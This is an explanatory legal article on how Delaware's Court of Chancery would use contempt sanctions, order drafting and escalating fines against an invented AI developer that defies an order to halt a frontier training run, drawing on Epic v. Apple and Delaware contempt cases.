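# Contempt sanctions and compliance supervision when an AI company defies a Delaware stop order

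## What happens when a Delaware court orders an AI company to stop training?

An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. Disobeying one is contempt of court, and a court that finds contempt can fine the offender, seize property or, if the offender is a person, order jail. A stop order is an injunction that forbids a company to start or continue specified AI training. There is no special procedure for enforcing one, so if a Delaware judge issued a stop order against a developer of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) and the developer kept training, the judge would apply the same rules as for a borrower who refuses to hand over a building.

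### The court and its reach

The Delaware Court of Chancery, founded in 1792, hears disputes over the internal affairs of Delaware corporations, mostly fights among shareholders, directors and officers about who runs a company and how. It is a court of equity, which means it mainly orders parties to do something or refrain from doing it, whereas ordinary courts of law mainly award money damages. It has no juries, so a single judge, either the chancellor or a vice chancellor, finds the facts, issues the injunction and later decides whether the company obeyed it.

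A Delaware court can order a company chartered in Delaware to stop training even if its chips are in Texas or abroad. US courts treat a corporation as at home in the state that chartered it, so a plaintiff can sue it there over things it did elsewhere. An injunction binds people and companies rather than equipment, so the judge needs power over the company that controls the chips, and the charter provides that power. Location matters if the court wants to seize property, because a Delaware writ has no automatic force in another state.

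At the end of 2025, most of the leading American AI developers had Delaware charters: OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic PBC, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta Platforms. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to some public benefit.) The exception was Elon Musk's xAI, which had a Nevada charter. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, left Delaware for Texas in 2024, though its subsidiaries can have charters in other states. A company's board and shareholders can move it to another state, but moving after a Delaware court has issued an order would not cancel the order.

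An AI company may also be several legal entities. The Florida Attorney General's complaint in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) names five OpenAI entities as defendants, plus the chief executive, Sam Altman. Anyone drafting a stop order would have to work out which entity employs the engineers and which holds the contracts for computing power, or name them all.

### Who can stop a training run

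A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, periodically saving a copy of the progress, called a checkpoint. The company's engineers can halt the run with a command, and the data center's operator, which may be a separate cloud company, can cut off the machines. A judge cannot do either directly, and a halted run can resume the next day from its last checkpoint.

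AI companies sometimes stop training voluntarily. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models until it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, 2026. A frontier developer can therefore technically halt training for a week or two, but the pause is little evidence of how one would respond if a court ordered it to stop and it wanted to continue.

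### No US court has done this yet

As of early December 2026, there are no reports of a US court ordering a frontier developer to stop training. Two sets of plaintiffs have asked courts outside Delaware for something close to that.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, acted first, suing OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. The case moved to federal court, but *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned it. On September 28, Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction in the Highlands County circuit court. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants a conditional ban that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida's lawyers used the company's public calls for regulation against it, arguing, "They have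 asked the government to tie them to the mast."

The second request is broader. On November 12, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law. A day later, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report on the AI lawsuit website Bot Mutiny, found no ruling in that case and described Florida's motion as still pending.

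Both suits rest on laws that protect consumers and the public. A Delaware case would more likely arise from the company's own legal structure, brought by a shareholder, for example, or by the state's attorney general to hold a public benefit corporation to its charter. Nobody has won such an order, so any account of what happens when a company defies one has to rely on the court's rules, contempt cases about other matters, and worked examples.

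### The Developer

The worked examples use an invented Delaware corporation, the Developer. A stop order takes effect when the Developer's 100-day training run has 40 days left. The Developer expects the finished model to add $20 billion to its value.

The Developer has already trained for 60 days, and if it ignores the order it will have its model in under six weeks. The $20 billion is its own forecast of what finishing is worth. Obeying wouldn't necessarily forfeit all of that, since the Developer would keep its day-60 checkpoint and might someday get permission to resume. But a delay could be expensive if rivals keep training, and the Developer's board may well treat the whole sum as at risk.

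### Civil and criminal contempt

Courts classify contempt as civil or criminal by the purpose of the sanction. They impose civil sanctions to make the disobedient party comply with the order, or to compensate the party harmed by the disobedience. They impose criminal sanctions to punish past disobedience and to defend the court's authority.

Suppose the Developer trains for ten days after the stop order. A fine for every further day of training is civil, because the Developer can avoid paying it by stopping. An order to pay the plaintiff's legal fees for proving the violation is also civil, because it compensates the plaintiff. A fixed fine for the ten days themselves is criminal, because the Developer would still owe it even if it stopped training immediately.

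Civil contempt allows looser procedure than criminal contempt because the company can end, or "purge," the contempt by complying. The plaintiff needs to show only that a violation is more likely than not. Criminal contempt carries criminal-law protections, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A civil fine meant to stop a training run no longer serves that purpose once the run is over, but the court can still punish the company for criminal contempt.

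### From order to sanction

The Delaware Court of Chancery's current rules on injunctions and contempt took effect on June 1, 2026, under *In re* (2026), an order that amended about thirty rules. Most of the changes brought the wording closer to the federal rules. According to the drafters' comments on the injunction and contempt rules, older Delaware decisions still serve as guidance.

A stop order could take any of three forms. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. The judge can issue one without hearing from the company, but then it lasts at most 10 days, which the judge can extend for cause by up to 30 more. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until trial and requires notice to the company first. A permanent injunction follows a final decision. For the first two, the plaintiff has to post security to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to have been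 wrong, and the Developer would surely ask for a large amount.

The order binds the company, its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, provided they actually know about it, even if they were never formally served. At the Developer, this would include the engineers running the job, and it could also include a cloud provider that had read the order and kept supplying chips for the forbidden run. These people are non-parties because nobody sued them, but under Rule 71 the court enforces an order against a non-party by the same procedure as against a party.

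Filing an appeal would not suspend the order either. A money judgment in the Delaware Court of Chancery is ordinarily stayed automatically for 30 days, but Rule 62(c) excludes injunctions from that stay. The Developer could ask for a stay during its appeal, and the judge could grant one with conditions, but the Developer would have to keep its chips idle until a court granted the stay.

If training continues anyway, the plaintiff goes back to the judge. A contempt case from spring 2026, though about real estate, gives a good idea of what follows. In *Global Capital Partners, LLC v. Green Sapphire Holdings Inc* (Laster, 2026), a company had borrowed $10 million, defaulted, and agreed in a settlement that the lender owned the subsidiary holding the properties. The borrower then kept obstructing the lender. After a trial, Vice Chancellor Laster ordered the borrower to clear up the lender's title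 and permanently barred it from claiming the subsidiary or the properties.

The borrower instead asked a bankruptcy court in Chicago to void the Delaware judgment, and told that court that it and a related entity had filed four more proceedings in Paris and the French Caribbean. The lender moved for an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not hold them in contempt. Laster issued the order on April 30. He addressed it to the borrower and to three men who were not parties to the case: two directors and the person who ultimately controlled the company.

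The borrower and the directors responded, but the controller did not. The borrower now said that it had filed only the Paris case and that the other three were drafts, which contradicted what it had told the bankruptcy court. It also argued that French law had required it to act as it did, but it offered no meaningful support, and its Delaware lawyer conceded at the hearing that he could not address French law.

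On June 23 Laster ruled on each act separately. Going to the bankruptcy court was not contempt, because it wasn't clear enough that the borrower had no right to ask that court about the limits of its own earlier order. The Paris case was contempt, as an open attack on a final judgment. So were the three Caribbean cases, whether the borrower had filed them or merely prepared them and claimed to have filed. He held all three men responsible along with the company, the silent one included. An AI developer's lawyers would notice the first of those rulings. A defendant with an arguable reason for what it did can escape a contempt finding even when its argument later fails, as this one did in Chicago. (What a plaintiff has to prove, and what counts as a good excuse, decides most contested cases.)

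The sanctions were restrained. Laster barred the borrower and the three men from continuing the foreign cases, except to tell the Paris court about his ruling and get the case there dismissed. He also ordered them to pay the other side's past and future expenses for the foreign cases and the contempt proceedings. This is compensatory civil contempt combined with a more explicit order. It suits a dispute in which the main harm is legal bills, but the Developer could easily afford to pay a plaintiff's legal bills.

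If the disobedient party does not purge the contempt after the sanction, the court escalates. Rule 70 provides some of the stronger measures. The court can order sequestration, which is the seizure of the party's property to compel obedience, and it can appoint someone else to perform an act the party refuses to perform, at that party's expense. Both provisions are written for orders that require an act. An order that only prohibits training does not require one, so a careful plaintiff might ask for an order that also requires a specific act, such as shutting down a named computing job or handing over the latest checkpoint. The court can also appoint a monitor to check whether the company is obeying.

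All this takes time, and the Developer, unlike the borrower, has a deadline, since it will finish its model 40 days after the stop order takes effect. Laster's ruling came 54 days after his order to show cause. At that pace, even if a judge issued such an order on the day the stop order took effect, the ruling would come two weeks after the model was finished. A judge who knew that the chips were running would presumably go much faster. The Delaware Court of Chancery is treated as always open for issuing orders, and if it restrains a company without notice, its rules let the company challenge the order on two days' notice, so hearings within days are not unusual there. But the plaintiff first has to find out that training has continued. The Developer can then dispute what the order covered and whether this training job fell under it, and each dispute that a judge takes seriously uses up some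 of the 40 days.

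## What counts as disobeying the order?

If the Developer keeps running the exact job that the stop order names, it has clearly disobeyed. A well-advised company would more likely halt that job, start a different one, and argue that the order doesn't cover the new one. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the order's wording and on how far a court will look beyond it.

### The Delaware test

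In his June 2026 ruling against the borrower, Laster said that a plaintiff seeking a contempt finding in Delaware must show that the other side was bound by a court order, knew about it, and violated it. The plaintiff need only prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard. Federal courts require clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, so a plaintiff with only indirect evidence of a hidden training run is better off in Delaware.

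The Developer could hardly deny that it knew about the order or was bound by it, so the dispute would be over whether it violated the order. Delaware judges have discretion here, and they look for a failure to obey "in a meaningful way," not merely a technical breach. A judge probably wouldn't find contempt if the engineers needed three hours after the order took effect to shut the cluster down safely, or if a forgotten script retrained a tiny test model over the weekend. But continuing the main run for ten more days would clearly be contempt.

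Even after finding a violation, a Delaware judge will consider good-faith efforts to comply or to repair the damage. This helps a company that missed one job among thousands and shut it down upon finding it. It helps much less when a company relies on an argument it can't support. The borrower's claims about French law, for example, did not help it at all.

Preparation can also be contempt. Laster counted even the drafting of the Caribbean lawsuits, because the judgment required the borrower to use its resources to carry out the judgment, and the borrower had used them to attack it. A stop order that only forbids training would give a judge a weaker basis for finding contempt if the Developer used its idle weeks to prepare a new run.

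### How specific the order has to be

Under Rule 65(d)(1), a Delaware judge who issues an injunction has to give reasons (or point to a ruling that gives them), state the terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what the order forbids or requires. These requirements are meant to give fair warning, so that people who face fines or jail for disobedience can tell from the order what would count as disobeying it.

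The order itself generally has to describe what it forbids, so a judge can't just forbid "the conduct described in the complaint". Unlike the federal rule, Delaware's lets the order refer to another document if that document is filed with it. A stop order's list of clusters, job numbers and checkpoints could run to many pages, so the judge could attach it as a schedule.

### A gap in the new contempt rule

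The text of the contempt rule changed on June 1, 2026. The old Rule 70(b), which the law firm Fox Rothschild quoted in full in a post about a 2012 case, covered "failure to obey a restraining or injunctive order". The new Rule 70(e) allows contempt when an order "entitles a party to performance of an act or possession of property" and doesn't mention injunctions. The Developer's lawyers could argue that Rule 70(e), read literally, doesn't cover an order that only forbids training, because such an order doesn't entitle the plaintiff to the performance of any act.

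A judge would probably reject the argument that Rule 70 no longer covers injunctions. In its official comment on the rule, the Delaware Court of Chancery described several deliberate changes, and dropping injunctions was not one of them. The drafters intended no other change in substance, so the older decisions still count. Laster cited two of them, from 2009 and 2019, in which the court held parties in contempt for taking part in lawsuits in Puerto Rico and Nevada. Those parties had done something forbidden, as the Developer would have.

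The contempt power also doesn't depend on the rule. Courts of equity punished disobedience long before written rules of procedure existed, and judges treat contempt as an inherent power of any court. Federal Rule 70, the model for Delaware's new text, is also about specific acts, yet federal judges regularly hold parties in contempt for violating orders that only prohibit conduct.

Laster quoted Rule 70(e) three weeks after it took effect and found that the Paris lawsuit violated the prohibitions in his judgment. But that judgment also required the borrower to act, so no court has yet applied the new text to an order that only forbids conduct. A plaintiff can avoid this uncertainty by asking the judge to order an act as well.

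### Five ways around a loose order

If the judge simply orders the Developer to "stop training its next frontier model", the Developer's engineers and lawyers will find the order less clear than it sounds when they try to work out what it prohibits.

Renaming the project is the weakest way for the company to evade the order. If the engineers load the day-60 checkpoint into a job with a new name and continue training, they are still training the same model, and a judge who learns about it will find contempt.

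The company could call the rest of the run fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data. If the model is the day-60 checkpoint, this is little better than renaming the run, since the computers adjust the same internal numbers in much the same way. But companies also fine-tune models they already sell, for example to make them better at filling in tax forms. That could hardly be called training the next frontier model, and a judge who read the order to cover it would shut down a business that nobody had complained about.

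Reinforcement learning is a harder case. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it heavily on models that have finished their initial training, and it can make them much more capable. The Developer could leave the day-60 checkpoint untouched and use all its chips for reinforcement learning on last year's model. That would obey the order read literally, because last year's model isn't the "next" one. But the order would achieve very little if the result were about as capable as the model the judge meant to stop.

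Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Developer could freeze the day-60 checkpoint, have it answer millions of questions, and train a smaller model on the answers. The Developer could then say that it never trained the checkpoint again and that the smaller model isn't a frontier model.

The Developer could also start a new training run at half the size and argue that it isn't "frontier" training. If the order doesn't define "frontier", there is no clear basis for rejecting that argument. A limit on computing power would help, but the Developer could train just below it, or train one model in several stages that each stay below it.

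Federal courts resolve ambiguities in favor of the party facing contempt, and Laster did much the same when he excused the borrower's bankruptcy filing. Under the loose order, the Developer would therefore have a decent chance of escaping contempt for reinforcement learning on an old model, distillation or a smaller run, at least the first time. The judge could then tighten the order, but the Developer would already have used its chips, though what it produced might be worth less than the $20 billion model.

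### Epic v. Apple

A long fight over Apple's App Store shows what happens when a company with a lot of money at stake looks for loopholes in an injunction. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Apple was taking a commission, typically 15% to 30%, on digital goods sold inside iPhone apps, and it barred app makers from directing customers from their apps to other ways of paying. In September 2021, after a trial without a jury, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Northern California rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that the ban on directing customers elsewhere violated California's unfair competition law.

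She explained this in 180 pages and issued a one-page injunction. The injunction barred Apple from prohibiting app makers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to outside payment methods, but it did not mention commissions.

Apple's internal planning came out later, and the judge described it in her contempt order, an appendix to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. In May 2023, Apple staff compared two plans. Under the first, Apple would charge no commission on purchases made through outside links but would restrict where the links could appear and what they looked like. Staff estimated that this would cost between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in revenue. Under the second, app makers could put links anywhere but would owe Apple a 27% commission, and the estimated cost was only tens of millions. Apple chose both the 27% commission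 and the restrictions.

The 27% commission was three points below Apple's usual 30%, but handling a payment outside Apple's system cost an app maker more than that. The dating company Bumble told Apple this that same month, and Apple's own figures confirmed it. Apple staff expected hardly any app makers to use the links. They also modeled "breakage", the share of customers who give up partway through a purchase, to find when linking out would lose an app maker more than it saved. Employees discussed how to make the warning screen "scarier". According to the judge, senior executive Phil Schiller had argued for complying with the injunction, but chief executive Tim Cook sided with the finance team.

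The plan took effect in January 2024, and in March Epic asked the judge to hold Apple in contempt. At a hearing that May, she began to suspect that Apple had made up its reasons for the plan to use in court, so she ordered it to hand over its documents. Apple claimed attorney-client privilege over more than a third of them and later withdrew about 42% of those claims. After a second hearing, in February 2025, she held Apple in civil contempt on April 30, more than 15 months after the injunction took effect, and said that Apple had profited from the delay.

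In Epic v. Apple, the judge barred Apple, immediately and permanently, from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app and from imposing most of its restrictions on links. She also ordered Apple to pay for the outside lawyers who reviewed its privilege claims and for Epic's legal fees on that issue. She found that a finance vice president had lied under oath, and referred him and the company to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt proceedings. She didn't fine Apple for its disobedience, which Epic had not asked her to do, but she warned that fines might follow if Apple tried again.

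Apple appealed, and in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but not all of the sanctions. Writing for the three judges in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, Smith (2025) reasoned that to "prohibit" something can mean to severely hinder it, and that a commission so high that no rational app maker would pay it has that effect. Two of the restrictions on links violated the injunction's literal terms. Apple had allowed "buttons" only if their outlines were invisible, and had limited calls to action to five templates. Smith assumed that the other restrictions, such as the warning screen, complied with the letter of the injunction, but still found contempt because Apple had designed them to defeat it.

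Apple also argued that its motives were irrelevant. Smith replied that a good-faith reading of an order can be a defense only if it is also objectively reasonable, and that Apple's reading was neither reasonable nor in good faith.

But the permanent ban on all commissions went too far. The injunction had barred only a prohibitive commission, and Apple had no way to get the ban lifted by offering a reasonable one. That made the ban look more like criminal punishment than a civil sanction. Smith sent the issue back to the trial judge, recommending that Apple charge nothing until she had approved a fee. He also let Apple stop app makers from making their links more prominent than Apple's.

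If a Delaware judge responded to a clever evasion by permanently banning the Developer from all training, the ban would risk the same kind of reversal.

### The question before the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, as Esfandiari reported in *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). The justices will review only one of the two issues Apple raised, according to iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026). The briefs since then discuss whether a court can hold a party in civil contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction when the injunction's text doesn't address what the party did.

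Apple argues that an order should give a party notice of exactly what it must not do, and that if the order has a gap, the other side can ask the judge to change it for the future. Its petition lists four federal appeals courts that it says already require such notice. In one of its examples, a judge blocked an Interior Department moratorium on offshore drilling, and the department promptly issued a new one with the same scope and substance. The judge found the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed in 2013 because the order had not forbidden a new moratorium. The Developer would similarly argue that an order to stop one training run does not forbid starting an equivalent one.

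Epic replied in November that there was "no fair ground of doubt" that Apple had deliberately tried to get around the injunction, and that Apple's approach would lead to endless "whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. The first phrase echoes a 2019 Supreme Court decision that allows civil contempt when a party had no objectively reasonable basis for thinking its conduct was lawful. The Court accepted an argument similar to the whack-a-mole one in 1949, when it refused to excuse an employer just because no order had specifically forbidden its particular scheme. The justices reasoned that a defendant could otherwise invent a new scheme after every order and never be in contempt.

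This description of the incentives seems right, and the problem is worse for a stop order than for an order about an app store. Epic had time to go back to court because the App Store would still exist in a year. A plaintiff trying to stop a 40-day training run might be able to go back only once before the run ends.

The federal government took no side on who should win but rejected the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). Apple could lose even if the justices agree with the government, because Smith's ruling on the commission rests partly on the meaning of "prohibit", and he found that two of the link restrictions broke the literal text. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reported on November 26 that Spotify and Microsoft have also backed Epic, along with the thirty-two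 states and the District of Columbia. The Court had not ruled as of early December.

The decision won't directly bind the Delaware Court of Chancery, because Apple's question is about the powers of federal courts and Delaware judges enforce their orders under state law. If the justices relied on the constitutional right to due process, though, the decision would bind the states too. Delaware judges would read it in any case, because the drafters of the 2026 rules borrowed federal wording so that lawyers could cite federal decisions more easily.

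If Apple wins broadly, the Developer will cite the decision in its first brief. If Epic wins, a plaintiff with a loosely worded order could argue that a huge reinforcement learning run on last year's model, started the morning after the order, plainly defeats the order's purpose. Delaware's test excludes trivial breaches, but it doesn't settle whether a serious evasion that the order's wording misses is contempt. Laster didn't have to decide that question because his judgment barred the borrower from "interfering in any way" with the lender's ownership, so he could treat the Paris lawsuit as a breach of the text itself.

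### A tighter stop order

A plaintiff shouldn't have to rely on the spirit of a stop order if the text can do the work. The following two clauses would cover all five dodges:

> 1. Until further order, the Developer shall not run, or have anyone else run, any computation that creates or changes the parameters of (a) the model identified in Schedule A, any saved copy of it, or any model trained from its parameters or on its outputs; or (b) any other model whose total training computation, counted from the start and including every earlier model whose parameters it builds on, exceeds the limit in Schedule A. This applies regardless of the project's name or the training method, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. Part (b) does not forbid updates to a model already on sale if all such updates after the date of this order together use less than 1% of the computation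 originally used to train it.
>
> 2. Within 24 hours, the Developer shall stop every job listed in Schedule B, preserve the latest checkpoint, and file an officer's sworn statement that it has done so. If the Developer is unsure whether planned work falls under paragraph 1, it shall ask the Court before starting that work.

"Parameters" are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The first clause forbids changing them, so it doesn't matter much what anyone calls the process. Part (a) covers renaming, fine-tuning the checkpoint and distilling it. Part (b) covers reinforcement learning on last year's model and the half-size run if the judge sets a sensible limit, for example the amount of computation that went into the Developer's best model already on sale. Counting computation from the start of training prevents the Developer from avoiding the limit by splitting a run into stages. The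 1% allowance leaves room for the tax forms.

The second clause requires acts, which fills the gap in Rule 70(e). It also makes good faith harder to plead, since a company that had doubts and didn't ask would have to explain why.

The order would still allow the Developer to make an existing model more useful without changing its parameters, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. The Developer could also collect data, build data centers and run small experiments that make the next large training run cheaper. A judge could forbid some of this too, but the broader the order, the more likely an appeals court is to narrow it.

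### Obeying while appealing

The Developer has to obey the stop order until a court suspends or reverses it, even if the Developer is convinced the order is wrong and even if it is right. If parties could ignore orders they thought were wrong, an injunction would bind only those who agreed with it. As Laster told the borrower, once the judgment was issued, the borrower had to comply with it.

An appeal doesn't suspend the order, because Rule 62(c) gives injunctions no automatic stay. Federal injunctions aren't automatically stayed pending appeal either, but the Delaware drafters stated this explicitly and extended it to all equitable relief. Asking the judge to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order either. A prompt request under Rule 59 makes a judgment non-final, but Rule 62(c) also excludes non-final orders from the automatic stay.

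The Developer can ask for a stay, first from the judge and then from the Delaware Supreme Court. Apple got one in 2021. The original injunction was due to take effect 90 days after the judge issued it, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it the day before that deadline. Apple then legally kept its old rules until January 2024. Stays were harder to get after the contempt finding. Gonzalez Rogers refused in advance to consider a stay of her new order, and in May 2026 Justice Elena Kagan declined to put the Ninth Circuit's ruling on hold. But in August the Supreme Court granted a short stay in the case after the trial judge had refused to pause it, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*.

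For the Developer, the request for a stay could matter more than the appeal. A six-week stay would give it enough time to finish the model without disobeying the order. A judge who anticipated this could refuse the stay, or could use Rule 62(c) to attach terms that protect the plaintiff. For example, the judge could let the run continue only if the Developer deposits every checkpoint with a third party and releases nothing.

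If the Developer obeys a preliminary order and later wins, it can claim its losses from the security the plaintiff posted. In Delaware it generally can't claim more than that amount, which is unlikely to be close to $20 billion. If it disobeys and later wins, it might escape the civil sanctions, which federal courts generally set aside when the judge should never have issued the order. Criminal contempt can still stand, as the US Supreme Court held in 1947 in a case about striking coal miners.

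## How large a fine can the court impose to force compliance?

Suppose the judge finds the Developer in contempt soon after the stop order takes effect, with most of the 40 days left. Nobody can jail a corporation, so the judge would pressure it mainly with a coercive fine, usually a daily one, that keeps growing until the company obeys. Rule 70 sets no minimum or maximum fine. The best guide to the amount is a 2023 dispute over unpaid legal bills, in which Laster showed how he chose the amount.

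### The $658.62 calculation

Purvi Gandhi-Kapoor had been chief financial officer of Hone Capital, which ran a venture capital fund. Its parent company fired her, and Hone sued her in California. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Hone and the fund to pay her legal expenses as the California case proceeded, a right known as advancement. By May 2023 they owed her $946,445 and had neither paid nor objected to any of the bills. She asked the court to fine each of them $10,000 a day.

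In *Gandhi-Kapoor v. Hone Capital LLC* (Laster, 2023), the vice chancellor held that a daily fine "must exceed the benefits of non-compliance". He took the benefit to be whatever the two companies could earn on the money they were holding back. American venture capital funds had returned an average of 25.4% a year over the previous 25 years, so the sum was:

$946,445 × 25.4% ÷ 365 = $658.62 a day

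He rounded this up to $1,000, partly to avoid suggesting mathematical precision and partly to give the companies another reason to pay promptly. The fine covered both companies together, so it was a twentieth of what Gandhi-Kapoor had requested.

The calculation is rough, partly because Laster left out the interest that the companies already owed her for paying late, which would have lowered the figure. More importantly, it only works if the companies were eventually going to pay. That was a fair assumption about a debt that wasn't going away, but if they could have held out forever, disobedience would have been worth the whole $946,445 to them, not just the return on it. For an AI company under a stop order, it matters a great deal whether the company would eventually comply.

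### Earlier daily fines

Laster also listed six earlier cases in which the court had used daily fines: $6,000 in 1978, $10,000 in 2012, $10,000 in 2013, $30,000 in 2019, $5,000 in 2020, and $10,000 in a ruling two days before his own. He misstated the 2012 fine. In that case, *Israel Discount Bank of New York v. First State Depository Company LLC*, a bank trying to get rare coins returned to a depository had asked for $10,000, but Parsons (2012) accepted that this might be more than was needed to make two small companies comply, and ordered $5,000.

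These judges mostly considered the size of the defendant or the deal. In 2009 the court threatened a shareholder with a fine of $20,000 a day if he didn't begin an arbitration within 30 days, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Aveta, Inc. v. Bengoa*. The judge considered this somewhat low for a deal worth over $157 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery called the $30,000 fine against the translation company TransPerfect for suing in Nevada "on the modest side" because bidders had valued the company at more than $750 million.

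If a judge applied the 2009 ratio to a $20 billion model, the fine would be about $2.5 million a day, or $800,000 with the 2019 ratio. But the size of a deal can be a poor measure of what someone gains by disobeying. TransPerfect's Nevada suit was over roughly $65,000 in fees, so three days of fines at $30,000 a day would have cost the company more than it could win. That fine was severe by Laster's later test, but the same amount would be trivial for the Developer.

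### What the method gives for the Developer

If the stop order only delays the $20 billion gain, Laster's calculation gives $20 billion × 25.4% ÷ 365, or about $13.9 million a day. This assumes that the Developer will eventually get permission to finish, that the model will be worth as much then as it is now, and that waiting costs the Developer what it would have cost a venture capital fund. The second assumption is doubtful, because rivals would keep training and a frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long.

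If obeying would destroy the gain, 40 days of defiance are worth $20 billion, or $500 million a day. That assumes the day-60 checkpoint becomes worthless and the Developer's own forecast is right, but companies are often too optimistic about their next product. The true figure is probably in between. For example, if the order lasted a year and the late model were worth half as much, defiance would gain the Developer $10 billion, or $250 million a day.

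| Daily fine | Total after 10 days | Total after 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, flat | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| $13.9 million, flat (obeying delays the gain) | $139 million | $557 million |
| $500 million, flat (obeying destroys the gain) | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| $30,000, doubling every day | $31 million | $33 quadrillion |

All four rows assume the fine starts on the first of the 40 days, which favors the plaintiff. If the judge allowed a week to comply, as Laster did, only 33 days would remain, and the fine would have to be about $606 million a day to reach $20 billion.

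A flat fine also becomes less effective as the run nears completion. Hone earned a little every day by not paying, but the Developer gains most of its $20 billion only when the run is finished. With ten days to go under the $500 million daily fine, the Developer already owes $15 billion whether or not it stops. Finishing will add $5 billion in fines and produce a model worth $20 billion, so it has a strong financial reason to continue. To make stopping the better choice, the judge would have to be charging more than $2 billion a day by then.

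A doubling fine deals with this because each day's fine is more than all the previous days' fines together. Starting from $30,000, the total is $15.7 billion after 19 days and passes $20 billion on day 20. But the fines start low enough that the Developer could train for two more weeks for less than $500 million in fines, then stop with a checkpoint from day 74 instead of day 60.

In 2023, after Twitter missed the deadline for handing over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant, a federal judge imposed a fine that started at $50,000 and doubled each day. Twitter finished complying a few days later and owed $350,000. It argued on appeal that a month's delay would have cost more than the world's gross domestic product. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the $350,000 because Twitter hadn't objected to the formula in time and the amount was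 reasonable for a company worth $40 billion. But it warned that a doubling fine would generally be improper without an upper limit on the daily amount.

A Delaware judge who took that advice could let the fine double each day from $30,000 up to a cap of $1 billion a day. It would reach the cap on day 17 and total about $26 billion over 40 days.

### Limits on the amount

A Delaware judge choosing a sanction has to use "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed", a phrase Laster quoted in Gandhi-Kapoor's case. He applied it in refusing, for the time being, her request for a receiver, an outsider who would take over enough of the companies' powers to pay her. A receiver is a drastic remedy, and she hadn't shown that milder ones would fail. The Developer would rely on the word "least" to argue for a smaller fine. The plaintiff would reply that a fine isn't "adequate" to stop the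 training if the Developer can treat it as a cost of training.

The sanction must also be "just and reasonable", the standard the Delaware Supreme Court would apply on appeal. An older federal case makes this vague standard somewhat clearer. In 1946 the federal government was running most of the country's soft-coal mines, which it had seized during a labor dispute. John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, declared the union's contract with the government terminated, and the miners went on strike despite a restraining order. The trial judge fined the union $3.5 million, roughly $50 million today.

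In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges who set a coercive fine to consider how much harm continued disobedience threatens, how likely the fine is to work, and how heavy a burden it would be given the defendant's financial resources. A rich AI company probably couldn't use its finances to argue against a fine in the millions, though it might against one in the billions. The threatened harm depends on why the judge issued the stop order. A judge who had found that the model could endanger the public could justify a much larger fine than one who was protecting a shareholder's right to vote.

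The justices thought $3.5 million was too much to impose outright. They kept $700,000 as punishment and made the other $2.8 million payable unless the union withdrew Lewis's notice within five days and told its members it had done so. A Delaware judge could do the same and order the Developer to pay, say, $25 billion unless it stopped by Friday. The pressure to stop would be immense until then. But if the Developer missed the deadline, it would owe the money even if it stopped on Saturday, so the judge would also need a daily fine to keep up the pressure.

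The company must also get a real chance to purge the contempt, and the time it needs depends on the task. The shareholder in the 2009 case had 30 days to start arbitrating, the coin companies had two business days, and Twitter had until 5 p.m. on the day of the hearing, after the judge checked that it could meet the deadline. Engineers can halt a training run in hours, so a judge would have little reason to give the Developer a week.

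### When a fine becomes criminal

The fine must be civil, because the US Constitution requires a jury trial before a court imposes a serious criminal fine, and the Delaware Court of Chancery has no juries. A judge can impose a criminal fine without meaning to, as one in Virginia did during another miners' strike.

In 1989 the judge ordered the United Mine Workers to stop, among other things, blocking the entrances to two companies' mines, throwing objects at their employees and scattering tire-puncturing spikes on the roads. After finding 72 violations, the judge announced that the union would be fined $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. By December the judge had found more than 400 further violations and imposed over $64 million in fines. About $12 million was to go to the mining companies and $52 million to the state and two counties. The judge considered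 these fines civil because the union could have avoided them by obeying.

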